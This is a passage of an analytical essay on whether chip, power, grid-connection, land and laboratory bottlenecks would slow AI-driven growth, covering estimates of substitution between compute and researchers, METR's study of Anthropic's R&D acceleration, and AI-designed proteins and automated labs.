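The AI industry also grew by taking chip capacity from other industries, which a whole economy could not do. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but a far smaller share of its advanced processors. For years they could get more processors and memory by outbidding phone makers. Analysts cited by CNAS expect the resulting memory shortage to shrink the personal computer market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026. Once AI companies have taken most of the existing capacity, they can grow only as fast as manufacturers build factories or improve the chips.

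### What the money bought

Money has been plentiful. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise another 75 percent in 2026. Five of them now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and natural gas. In the United States, spending on computing infrastructure doubled to 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

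The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, and since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months. Where supply could not expand, spending raised prices instead. CNAS notes that renting an H100 costs more than it did several years ago, although computing normally becomes cheaper as better chips reach the market.

Finance could eventually become a limit too. In June, Epoch AI calculated that investment by five large technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. In a later case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But computing capacity could not keep growing at its current pace for long unless AI workers began to raise economic output substantially or chips improved much faster. Computing power per dollar doubles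 about every two and a half years, so multiplying new capacity by 2.5 each year means almost doubling annual spending. At that rate, US spending would rise from 1.4 to 14 percent of GDP in about three and a half years, while investment of all kinds is now 20 percent of GDP.

### Waiting for electricity

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 by 2030, about 3 percent of the world total. It expects consumption at AI-focused data centers to triple over the same period, growing about 25 percent a year. If the stock of chips instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improved at its usual rate, consumption at these data centers would rise 18-fold in five years. The IEA thinks shortages of chips and power equipment make such rapid growth less likely in the near term. After 2030, it thinks consumption could grow faster than expected,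 because today's investment will have relieved some of those shortages.

Electricity supply normally grows far more slowly than this. US consumption rose 2 percent in 2025, and data centers accounted for around half of the increase, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that China's consumption will grow 5.5 percent in 2026. A large grid can evidently expand that fast, but at that rate it would take 13 years to double.

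In the United States, much of the delay comes before construction. A company that wants to connect a power plant waits in an interconnection queue while the grid operator studies whether the network can take the extra power. The July 2026 edition of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual count, as summarized by the American Public Power Association, found 2,061 gigawatts of generation and storage waiting at the end of 2025, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 two years earlier. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) put the total at 1,919 gigawatts by the end of June 2026. S&P Global (2026), which counts differently, reported 1,740 gigawatts in June.

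Most of these plants will never be built. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent. At the same rate, about 270 of the 2,061 gigawatts would come into operation. The typical project that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years for it, and the typical wait from request to operation is more than five years. The process took less than two years for plants built between 2000 and 2007, according to the American Public Power Association's account of the previous edition. Construction alone therefore cannot explain the five-year wait.

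There are signs of improvement. Four large regional grid operators signed record volumes of agreements in 2025, and many operators are starting to use AI to speed up the studies. The IEA suggests connecting data centers sooner if they agree to cut demand when the grid is short of power, which would let the existing network serve more customers.

Some developers are avoiding the queue for grid connections by planning their own gas-fired power plants next to data centers. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the IEA's research, reports that they have proposed 70 gigawatts of onsite power but have only 5.6 under construction. The IEA calculates that a data center that depends on its own generators needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. This extra capacity worsens the shortage of gas turbines, orders for which had already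 risen 70 percent in 2025. Developers who avoid the queue may therefore be delayed by the turbine shortage instead.

### Equipment or permission?

Abundant labor would shorten some of these waits more than others, depending on the cause.

| Item | Typical wait | Main cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI data center | Under 2 years | Construction | Epoch AI |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | Too few factories | *The IEA Weighs in* |
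| Transformer | 2–3 years | Too few factories | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Advanced chip factory | 2–4 years or more | Construction, especially of clean rooms | CNAS |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years | Too few factories | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Connection agreement for a US power plant | Over 3 years | Permission: studies and contracts | American Public Power Association |

AI workers could do the engineering for a connection study much faster, but if the grid needs a new line, the project also needs equipment and land permits. The wait for a turbine is mostly due to a backlog of orders. Manufacturers could shorten it by expanding, but like the memory makers, they are wary of building factories that might later stand idle.

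Long lead times alone would not rule out fast growth. The delay formula in Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, implies that an economy that would grow 80 percent a year without delays would still grow 31 percent a year if all capital took three years to come into use, and 24 percent if it took five. Both are severe assumptions, since most equipment arrives much sooner. Delays would slow growth more at the beginning, when no half-finished factories are about to open.

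### Land, minerals and a 5 percent share

The amount of land is fixed, but people have built on little of it. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that urban and built-up land covers 1.5 million of the 100 million habitable square kilometers, which leaves room for it to expand about 67-fold. That overstates the available room, because farms and forests occupy much of the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use.

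A fixed input can slow growth long before anyone uses it up, if other inputs replace it poorly. To see how much, let Y be output compared with its starting level, and suppose the fixed input begins with a share s of income. Because its quantity never changes, the earlier formula for income shares simplifies to

share = s × Y^((1 − σ)/σ)

Each input's income share also measures how strongly output responds to it, so when investment expands everything else,

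growth of output = (1 − share) × growth of everything else

At σ = 1 the exponent in the formula for the share is zero, so a 5 percent share stays at 5 percent. If everything else grows 50 percent a year, output grows 47.5 percent (treating both as continuous rates). When σ is below one, the share rises as output grows, which slows growth.

| Output compared with the start | Share at σ = 1 | Share at σ = 0.8 | Share at σ = 0.5 | Share at σ = 0.3 |
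|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 times | 5% | 6% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 times | 5% | 7% | 15% | 65% |
| 10 times | 5% | 9% | 50% | Out of reach |
| 100 times | 5% | 16% | Out of reach | Out of reach |

At σ = 0.5, the fixed input takes half of all income once output has grown tenfold, and the same 50 percent growth in everything else then raises output by only 25 percent. At σ = 0.3, the same small input keeps output from ever exceeding 3.6 times its starting level.

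Binder makes the common argument that because mining is only about 1 percent of output, even large increases in its costs would barely slow growth. That is true while mining's share stays small. But if the supply of minerals were completely fixed and the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 0.3, an input with a 1 percent share would still cap output at about seven times its starting level. Binder's more important argument is that there are enough minerals for a far larger economy, and that mines can extract more of them at a higher cost. Oil is the exception, because Binder expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold.

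### Saving energy and switching materials

Rising prices encourage people to replace a scarce input. At σ = 0.5, once output has grown tenfold, the fixed input costs a hundred times as much relative to other goods. Few firms would keep using the same methods at that price, but how much they could save depends on how long they have to adapt.

During the memory shortage, prices for some kinds of memory rose sevenfold, but manufacturers could not quickly supply a good substitute. CNAS reports that Meta decided to keep some older data centers running for longer. Phone and computer makers had to raise prices or sell less. Over a year or two, then, σ between memory and the rest of a computer seems very low.

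Given more time, engineers have greatly reduced the energy needed for computing. The IEA finds that better software and hardware have recently cut energy use per AI task at least tenfold a year. Total consumption still rose, because people use AI more and because making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Not every method of saving energy can continue. Chip designers gained a lot by letting AI systems calculate with less precise numbers, going from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, but Epoch AI sees little room to go further.

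Chips' computing per watt and computing per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on chips still requires about as much power as before. A company that doubles its spending on chips therefore needs roughly twice the power.

Savings elsewhere look smaller. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or about 3 percent of the world's final energy consumption. The estimate counts only applications that exist today, and abundant AI workers might design much better ones. But an economy that grew tenfold would need far larger savings or far more energy.

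The IEA also expects any extra economic growth from AI to raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4 percent by 2035, mainly because it assumes the growth will come from services such as finance and software. That forecast is a poor guide to the expansion Binder describes, in which the economy turns to making machinery, metals and buildings.

Switching to another source of energy helps growth more than saving energy does. If oil ran short and people chose not to burn coal or gas, Binder expects solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants to replace them. At today's costs, the economy would then take closer to two years than one to double. The switch would replace a fuel that investment cannot create with equipment that factories can make, so growth would again depend on how fast those factories expand.

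## Can better reasoning replace computing power in AI research?

AI companies need chips both to run AI workers and to look for better ways of building AI. Their researchers think of ideas, write the code and then test the ideas with computing power known as experimental compute. AI systems already do much of the thinking while chips remain scarce, so this industry is the closest thing to a live test of the bottleneck objection. The evidence so far is mixed. The most direct attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and researchers produced both 2.58 and roughly zero from the same data. Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, but extra chips may explain part of that.

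### Plenty of code, not enough chips

At least one kind of cognitive labor, writing code, has become abundant inside these companies. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

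Companies cannot multiply their chips as easily. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the training run that produces a finished model as the last step in a long and expensive process. Before that run, a company tests ideas at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases.

Reasoning should be able to replace experiments relatively easily in AI research, because the experiments are computer programs. Researchers can shrink them, copy them or stop them halfway, and don't have to wait for cells to grow as a biologist does. A low σ here would therefore weaken the case that clever design can replace slower kinds of experiment.

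### One history, two elasticities

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model a company that is trying to improve its algorithms:

speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of algorithms, K is experimental compute and L is cognitive labor. F combines K and L into research effort, using the same constant-elasticity formula as the earlier production function. The exponent φ measures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and θ is a constant.

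Once an AI system can replace a human researcher, L includes AI workers. Better algorithms let the company run more of these workers on the same chips, and the workers then improve the algorithms further. Whitfill and Wu ask when this loop would make A grow explosively with no additional chips. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between K and L. In the table, γ is the weight on compute in F.

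| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below one, research effort approaches a ceiling no matter how many AI workers are added. An explosion then requires φ above one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because it would mean that even a fixed team of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion. When σ is above one, there is no such ceiling. Whitfill and Wu cite work by Erdil and colleagues, which found it possible that φ + λ exceeds one, though the evidence was mixed.

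The table makes the boundary at σ = 1 look sharper than it would be in practice. If compute and labor have equal weights, unlimited labor doubles research effort at σ = 0.5 but multiplies it by 512 at σ = 0.9, a ceiling so high that it would hardly matter to a company.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. (The periods they list for the four companies add up to only 25.) They assume that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and computing power, so they can infer σ from how much compute per employee increased as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper and its use per employee rose proportionally more, which gives a σ of 2.58.

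The other version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models of the day, so each useful experiment takes more computing power as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore replace K in the formula with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is roughly its experimental compute divided by the compute used for training. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

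An invented example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, and companies use 380 times as much of it per employee. Then σ is 2.58 when measured using raw computing power, because 10^2.58 is 380. Now suppose the largest training runs grew 1,000-fold over the same years. A near-frontier experiment then costs 100 times as much relative to pay, and companies run 62 percent fewer of them per employee. This small response to a large rise in cost implies a σ of only 0.21.

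With equal weights and fixed chips, a hundredfold increase in cognitive labor would raise research effort about 35-fold at σ = 2.58 and not at all at σ = 0. Sampling error cannot explain the gap between the two estimates of σ. Even with the larger of Whitfill and Wu's two error estimates, the 95 percent ranges, roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the higher estimate and −0.9 to 0.7 for the lower, do not overlap.

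Data on prices and quantities cannot separate substitution from changes in technology, the same problem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez identified for capital and labor. The frontier version is mathematically the same as the standard equation with the productivity of compute falling as models get bigger. Estimating σ therefore requires first deciding whether that productivity fell, and by how much.

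Whitfill and Wu's data are too weak to settle whether better reasoning can replace computing power. They had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the frontier version, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did. Their headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff, and for many years they estimated wages from job postings and salary websites.

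The paper's argument for the simpler version is that it uses better data. Its argument for the other version is that adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the estimate enormously, which should not have happened if the simpler version were correct. This check is less informative than it looks, because experimental compute is always a third of training compute in the paper's data, which puts training compute on both sides of the equation. The added variable can therefore fit the data closely, including its errors, and leave little for prices to explain.

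### More knowledge from each experiment

Tom Davidson, co-author of *The Industrial Explosion*, argues in the 2025 post *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that estimates of σ from ordinary industries are too low for AI research. Davidson doubts that an unlimited number of brilliant researchers, thinking at any speed, would face a ceiling as low as the doubling at σ = 0.5. Researchers with that much time to think could plan each experiment more carefully, test ideas on small models and look for improvements that need little computing power.

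Skeptics reply that researchers must eventually test promising ideas at full scale, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Whitfill and Wu's frontier version can represent both positions through a number, x, for how much researchers gain by extrapolating from small experiments. If they can learn as much from a test a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments.

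If x is constant, it doesn't affect whether progress explodes. But if AI workers became better than people at extrapolating, x would rise as AI improved, and the supply of useful experiments would grow without new chips. Davidson could then be right about the outcome even if σ between labor and experiments were close to zero.

Past progress doesn't decide the matter either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If progress had depended only on near-frontier experiments, and companies could afford no more of them than before, the researchers they hired in those years would have contributed nothing. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress in algorithms has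 historically depended on continued growth in computing power. Researchers have never had to keep up that pace with a fixed supply of chips.

### How strong the feedback must be

Even if better reasoning replaces some computing power, AI progress might not keep accelerating, because improvements get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can drive it without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

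Their condition measures how strongly a 1 percent improvement in algorithms affects the rate of further improvement. It acts through two routes. Existing knowledge can make new ideas easier or harder to find, and better algorithms also make AI systems more capable, which helps with the research. In the simplest version of the model, progress accelerates by itself if

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

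where each effect is the percentage response to a 1 percent change. If the direct effect were 0.4, for instance, the product in brackets would have to exceed 0.6. Full automation of research is therefore not enough for an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would unquestionably cause one, but in this model diminishing returns can still make progress fizzle out.

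A shortage of experimental compute weakens the last link in the chain, the effect of capability on research. If compute and capability are strong complements, each further gain in capability helps research less than the one before. The sum could then start above one and later drop below it, so progress would accelerate only until chips run short.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the condition with data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' scores on many benchmarks. They calculate that, for the condition to hold, each one-unit rise in the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at around 9 percent, based on reports of how much AI has helped engineers since coding agents appeared. Over ten units, a 9 percent gain per unit would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase the condition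 requires.

They call this calculation rough, and it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which they may misjudge. There is ample evidence that the return has been rising. Even below the threshold, AI can affect the pace of research, and progress can still speed up for years while companies keep adding chips and people.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published the most detailed outside study of such a speed-up in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes its design. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

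METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
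| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimates also apply only to well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are nearing the top scores on many of the benchmarks.

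METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). But it depends on companies for access, and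 it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could reduce that access.

The redactions matter most for the question of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Anthropic might have avoided a shortage of experimental compute because AI workers needed fewer experiments, which would be evidence against the bottleneck objection. Or it might have obtained more chips, which would only show that it could afford to relieve the bottleneck.

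### What a doubling implies about σ

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's figure to infer how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms, so if capability improves twice as fast with no extra boost from training compute, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast.

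Researchers' labor is only one input to better algorithms. If labor and experimental compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is one, researchers must work four to nine times faster to make research two to three times faster without more compute. Cotra raises the requirement to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive.

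The staff's figure allows a rough calculation of σ. If the figure is right, labor and experimental compute have equal weights, and experimental compute has only kept to its earlier trend, then a two- to threefold speed-up in research implies a σ between about 0.55 and 0.84. Labor and compute would be complements, but much easier to substitute for each other than in the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model.

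The result depends heavily on the assumption about compute. If Anthropic had also doubled its experimental compute relative to the earlier trend, research could have gone twice as fast even with no substitution (σ = 0). The twelvefold figure is also uncertain because it comes from people's impressions of their own productivity.

### The case for extra chips

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic probably expanded its experimental compute. When AI makes researchers faster, they produce more ideas worth testing, so a sensible company buys more computing power to test them. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because training a finished model and testing ideas are different uses of chips.

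Tadepalli uses an equation by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

Doubling the pace of progress requires 3.5 times as much labor if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. When both double, labor therefore accounts for 55 percent of the speedup and compute for 45 percent. METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80 percent in the same proportions attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI itself and 36 percent to experimental compute, with 20 percent left for other causes. Tadepalli therefore claims that AI explains less than half of the acceleration, but does not claim that compute explains more than half.

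The assumption that compute grew in proportion to researchers' speed is the weak point. A company would expand compute that much if each additional improvement were worth as much as the last and extra compute cost no more than the existing supply. With chips scarce, the company may have to take the extra compute from training or from paying customers, which makes it increasingly expensive. Anthropic would then have expanded its experiments less, and AI would deserve more of the credit. But METR's figure would be right only if Anthropic had expanded them very little. If labor and compute together explained the whole acceleration, AI would deserve 80 percent of the credit only if a company whose researchers had become ten times faster had just doubled its experimental compute.

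METR's estimate and Tadepalli's can both be right because they measure different things. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra compute, so AI can be the ultimate cause of most of the acceleration. But the bottleneck objection is about what AI labor could have achieved without extra compute, so Tadepalli's lower share is the relevant one. One company can also buy chips that its rivals would have used, but the industry as a whole cannot.

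A third explanation is that the speedup may have come mainly from new training methods, rather than from AI labor or additional experiments. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), that OpenAI's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Coding agents were not yet good enough to be the cause. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so it may have benefited later from the same training methods.

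This fits the public data well, and METR agrees that factors other than help from AI probably contributed in late 2025. But METR thinks AI has become the main cause since then, for reasons that Anthropic redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling is hardly evidence about σ, because it came from a new method that happened to work.

### Choosing better experiments

A more direct test would hold the ability to run experiments constant by having one coding agent run them all, while either human experts or an AI system chose them and interpreted the results. If the AI system reached the same results with less computing power, the saving would have to come from better choices, because researchers' incentives and hidden purchases of chips could not explain it.

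Repeating the test with newer AI systems would show whether the number of useful experiments per chip rises as AI improves, much as x could in Whitfill and Wu's model. But choosing experiments better can save at most the computing power that unnecessary experiments use.

That limit could be close or far away, depending on how much experimental compute goes to full-size tests that a company cannot skip. Suppose these tests use half the compute and exploratory tests use the other half. Making exploratory tests twice as efficient would stretch the whole supply by only a third, and perfect judgment, which would eliminate them, would stretch it twofold. If full-size tests used only a tenth of the compute, the same improvements would stretch the supply 1.8-fold and tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and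 running AI systems. Figures on the size of the experiments would be just as useful, because they would show how much compute better judgment could still save.

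## Can better reasoning replace laboratory experiments?

Most experiments outside AI research are physical, and researchers have to wait for cells to grow, animals to age or materials to wear out. Better reasoning can make some of these tests unnecessary and reduce the number of others, but it rarely shortens those that remain. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes AI models that designed new proteins in one or two days, a job that has historically taken specialists weeks or months. Laboratory tests of such designs still take weeks.

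### What determines the wait

Researchers usually learn in rounds. They design a test, run it, interpret the result and use it to design the next test, so

total wait = number of rounds × (design time + running time + interpretation time)

Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each with two weeks of design, four weeks in the laboratory and two weeks of interpretation, for a total of 80 weeks. If AI workers could design and interpret the experiments instantly, the project would take 40 weeks. If they also learned enough from each round to need only five rounds, it would take 20. Reasoning can reduce the need for experiments in four ways, which affect cost and waiting time differently.

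| Way of saving experiments | Effect on cost | Effect on waiting time | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the result | Saves the full cost of each test avoided | No wait for an avoided test | None, if the prediction needs no check |
| Choosing better tests | Fewer tests for each discovery | Fewer rounds | One full test |
| Running more tests at once | More equipment, with little saving per test | Fewer rounds, if the tests are independent | The longest single test |
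| Learning more from each test | Fewer follow-up tests | Fewer rounds and faster interpretation | One full test |

A full test can take days or years. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so growing a thousand times as many takes about ten days. A mouse lives for two or three years, and a study of whether a drug extends its life takes about as long. Tests of materials are easier to shorten, because heat speeds up many kinds of aging. A common rule of thumb is that the chemical reactions involved double in speed with every 10°C increase, so a test at 40°C above normal would compress ten years of aging into seven and a half months. The shortcut fails if the heat causes damage that would never occur in ordinary use, and engineers may need slower tests to find that out.

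### Predicting the result

Protein structure is the standard example of a prediction replacing an experiment. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, and its public database holds more than 200 million predictions. Researchers can often use a prediction instead of a measurement, which saves money and time.

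Protein structure was an unusually favorable problem for AI. AlphaFold could replace later experiments because it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades and stored in a common format. No such collection exists for most biological questions. Knowing a protein's shape also leaves much of its behavior uncertain. Hall (2026) points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that researchers must still make a protein and test it in a living system to confirm what it does.

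Predicting how whole cells behave would replace a much wider range of tests. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, in 2025 developers released several major "virtual cell" models, which are designed to predict how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes without laboratory work. If these models became as reliable as AlphaFold, biologists could skip many experiments that now take weeks. But developers would first need many real experiments to train and check the models.

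*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer immediately and at almost no cost. An AI system can therefore propose huge numbers of answers and keep the correct ones. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and may only partly answer the question, so an AI system has far fewer results to learn from.

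### Choosing better tests

When researchers cannot predict a result, they can still avoid tests that are likely to fail. Anthropic measured this in an experiment where its models designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, as many medicines do. The models had almost no human guidance. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 of the designs, and 354 attached to their targets. The models succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. Between 22 and 35 percent of designs worked, depending on the model and setup, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent in other projects.

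At a success rate of 12.5 percent, a researcher needs to test eight designs on average to find one that works. At 35 percent, the average is about three, which cuts the number of tests by almost two-thirds. The wait changes less, because laboratories test designs in batches. Even at the lower rate, a batch of 30 independent designs has a 98 percent chance of containing at least one success, so most projects would not have needed a second batch. Better designs save a batch only when a project needs something rarer, such as a design that binds exceptionally tightly to its target. Some of the models' designs bound several times more tightly than the best previously published ones.

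Most of the time saved came from the design stage. If design and testing each took four weeks, cutting design to two days would shorten the project from 56 days to 30. Making design instant would save only two more days.

The comparison with other projects is imperfect because their targets differed, and some targets are much harder than others. None of the 90 designs for one large bacterial protein worked. A public design competition for a protein called RBX1 offers a fairer comparison. In it, 40 percent of one model's designs worked, compared with 3.7 percent of the human entrants' designs. This is good evidence that AI can choose tests better than most people. But a minibinder is only an early step toward a drug, and Anthropic attributes many of the remaining delays to policy and operations rather than scientific skill.

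### Robots that run tests day and night

Researchers can also run many tests at once instead of one after another. This takes more equipment, which automated laboratories provide and run with few people. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a visit to one of the best known, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Its robots mix powders, bake them in ovens, examine the products with X-rays and test how well battery materials conduct. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments.

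The A-Lab goes through this cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Running around the clock instead of 40 hours a week accounts for a factor of only 4.2. The remaining factor of about 24 must come mainly from handling more samples at once and wasting less time between steps, because a powder needs just as long in the oven when a robot loads it.

The robots still depend on people to set the direction of the research and to help when something goes wrong. When the robots cannot recover from a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an ingredient running out, the system alerts a graduate student, who checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

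In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, the A-Lab team originally reported making 41 new materials, out of 58 it had targeted, in 17 days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and *Nature* later published a correction. One objection was that some products were probably known compounds whose atoms were less neatly ordered than the team's predictions assumed.

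The dispute matters for the bottleneck objection because checking the materials was much slower than producing them. Suppose checking by people originally took 5 percent of the time needed for each material. If robots did everything else 100 times faster, the whole process would be only about 17 times faster.

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories mostly handle certain chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that the cost can be prohibitive. Because these laboratories are physical capital, more investment can produce more of them. Abundant AI workers could help by designing cheaper robots and repairing faults at night, but a laboratory would still have to wait for its longest test to finish, however many robots it had.

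### Learning more from each test

Some of the wait between experiments is time spent waiting for a person. In a second trial, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 5 model raw files from two instruments that chemists use to check a compound's identity and purity. The instruments take only minutes to run, but the laboratory finished its report four days after the first measurement. The model returned its analyses in 23 and 19 minutes, and they closely matched the laboratory's. The model put the purity at 96.4 percent, and the laboratory put it at 96.33 percent.

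The four-day difference exaggerates how much work the model saved. According to the laboratory's records, processing one of the spectra takes about two minutes of hands-on time. The staff had other work, and three days after the first measurement they ran a second one to clear up an ambiguity. The model proposed the same measurement from the first set of data. With immediate analysis, the staff might have run the second measurement on the first day, so faster interpretation can shorten a project even when it saves little labor.

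AI workers can also reexamine old experiments. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), which draws most of its examples from physics and biology, argues that where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare past results with competing hypotheses at a scale no individual could match and use them to design a sharper next test. This works only if the old data contain the answer. If two possible causes always changed together in past experiments, analyzing those data can't separate their effects, and someone has to run an experiment that changes only one.

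### Amodei's returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known argument that these savings would be very large in total. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) proposed measuring how much being smarter would help with a task, and how soon. He called this the marginal returns to intelligence, by analogy with the returns to labor or capital. He named five limits on those returns: the speed of the physical world, a shortage of good data, the complexity of systems such as the human body, rules and other constraints from people, and the laws of physics.

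Amodei accepts that these factors would limit AI severely at first. Over time, he expects AI to find ways around most of them, for instance by inventing experiments on cells that answer questions biologists now study in live animals. He therefore agrees with much of the bottleneck objection and disagrees mainly about how long the limits would last.

Amodei bases his estimate for biology on a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, that let researchers measure or change living things in new ways. He thinks researchers make about one of these a year and that together they arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. If powerful AI raised that rate at least tenfold, biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI, he means millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

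The case for high returns depends on whether talent or laboratory capacity has held these discoveries back. Amodei points out that a few researchers make them repeatedly, which suggests that talent matters. But success also brings researchers more money, equipment and students, so greater capacity could explain the same pattern. He also notes that biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use for gene editing. This is a strong example of a missed idea, though it looks clearer in hindsight. Bacteria had many other unexplained features, and AI workers would have needed experiments to learn which were useful.

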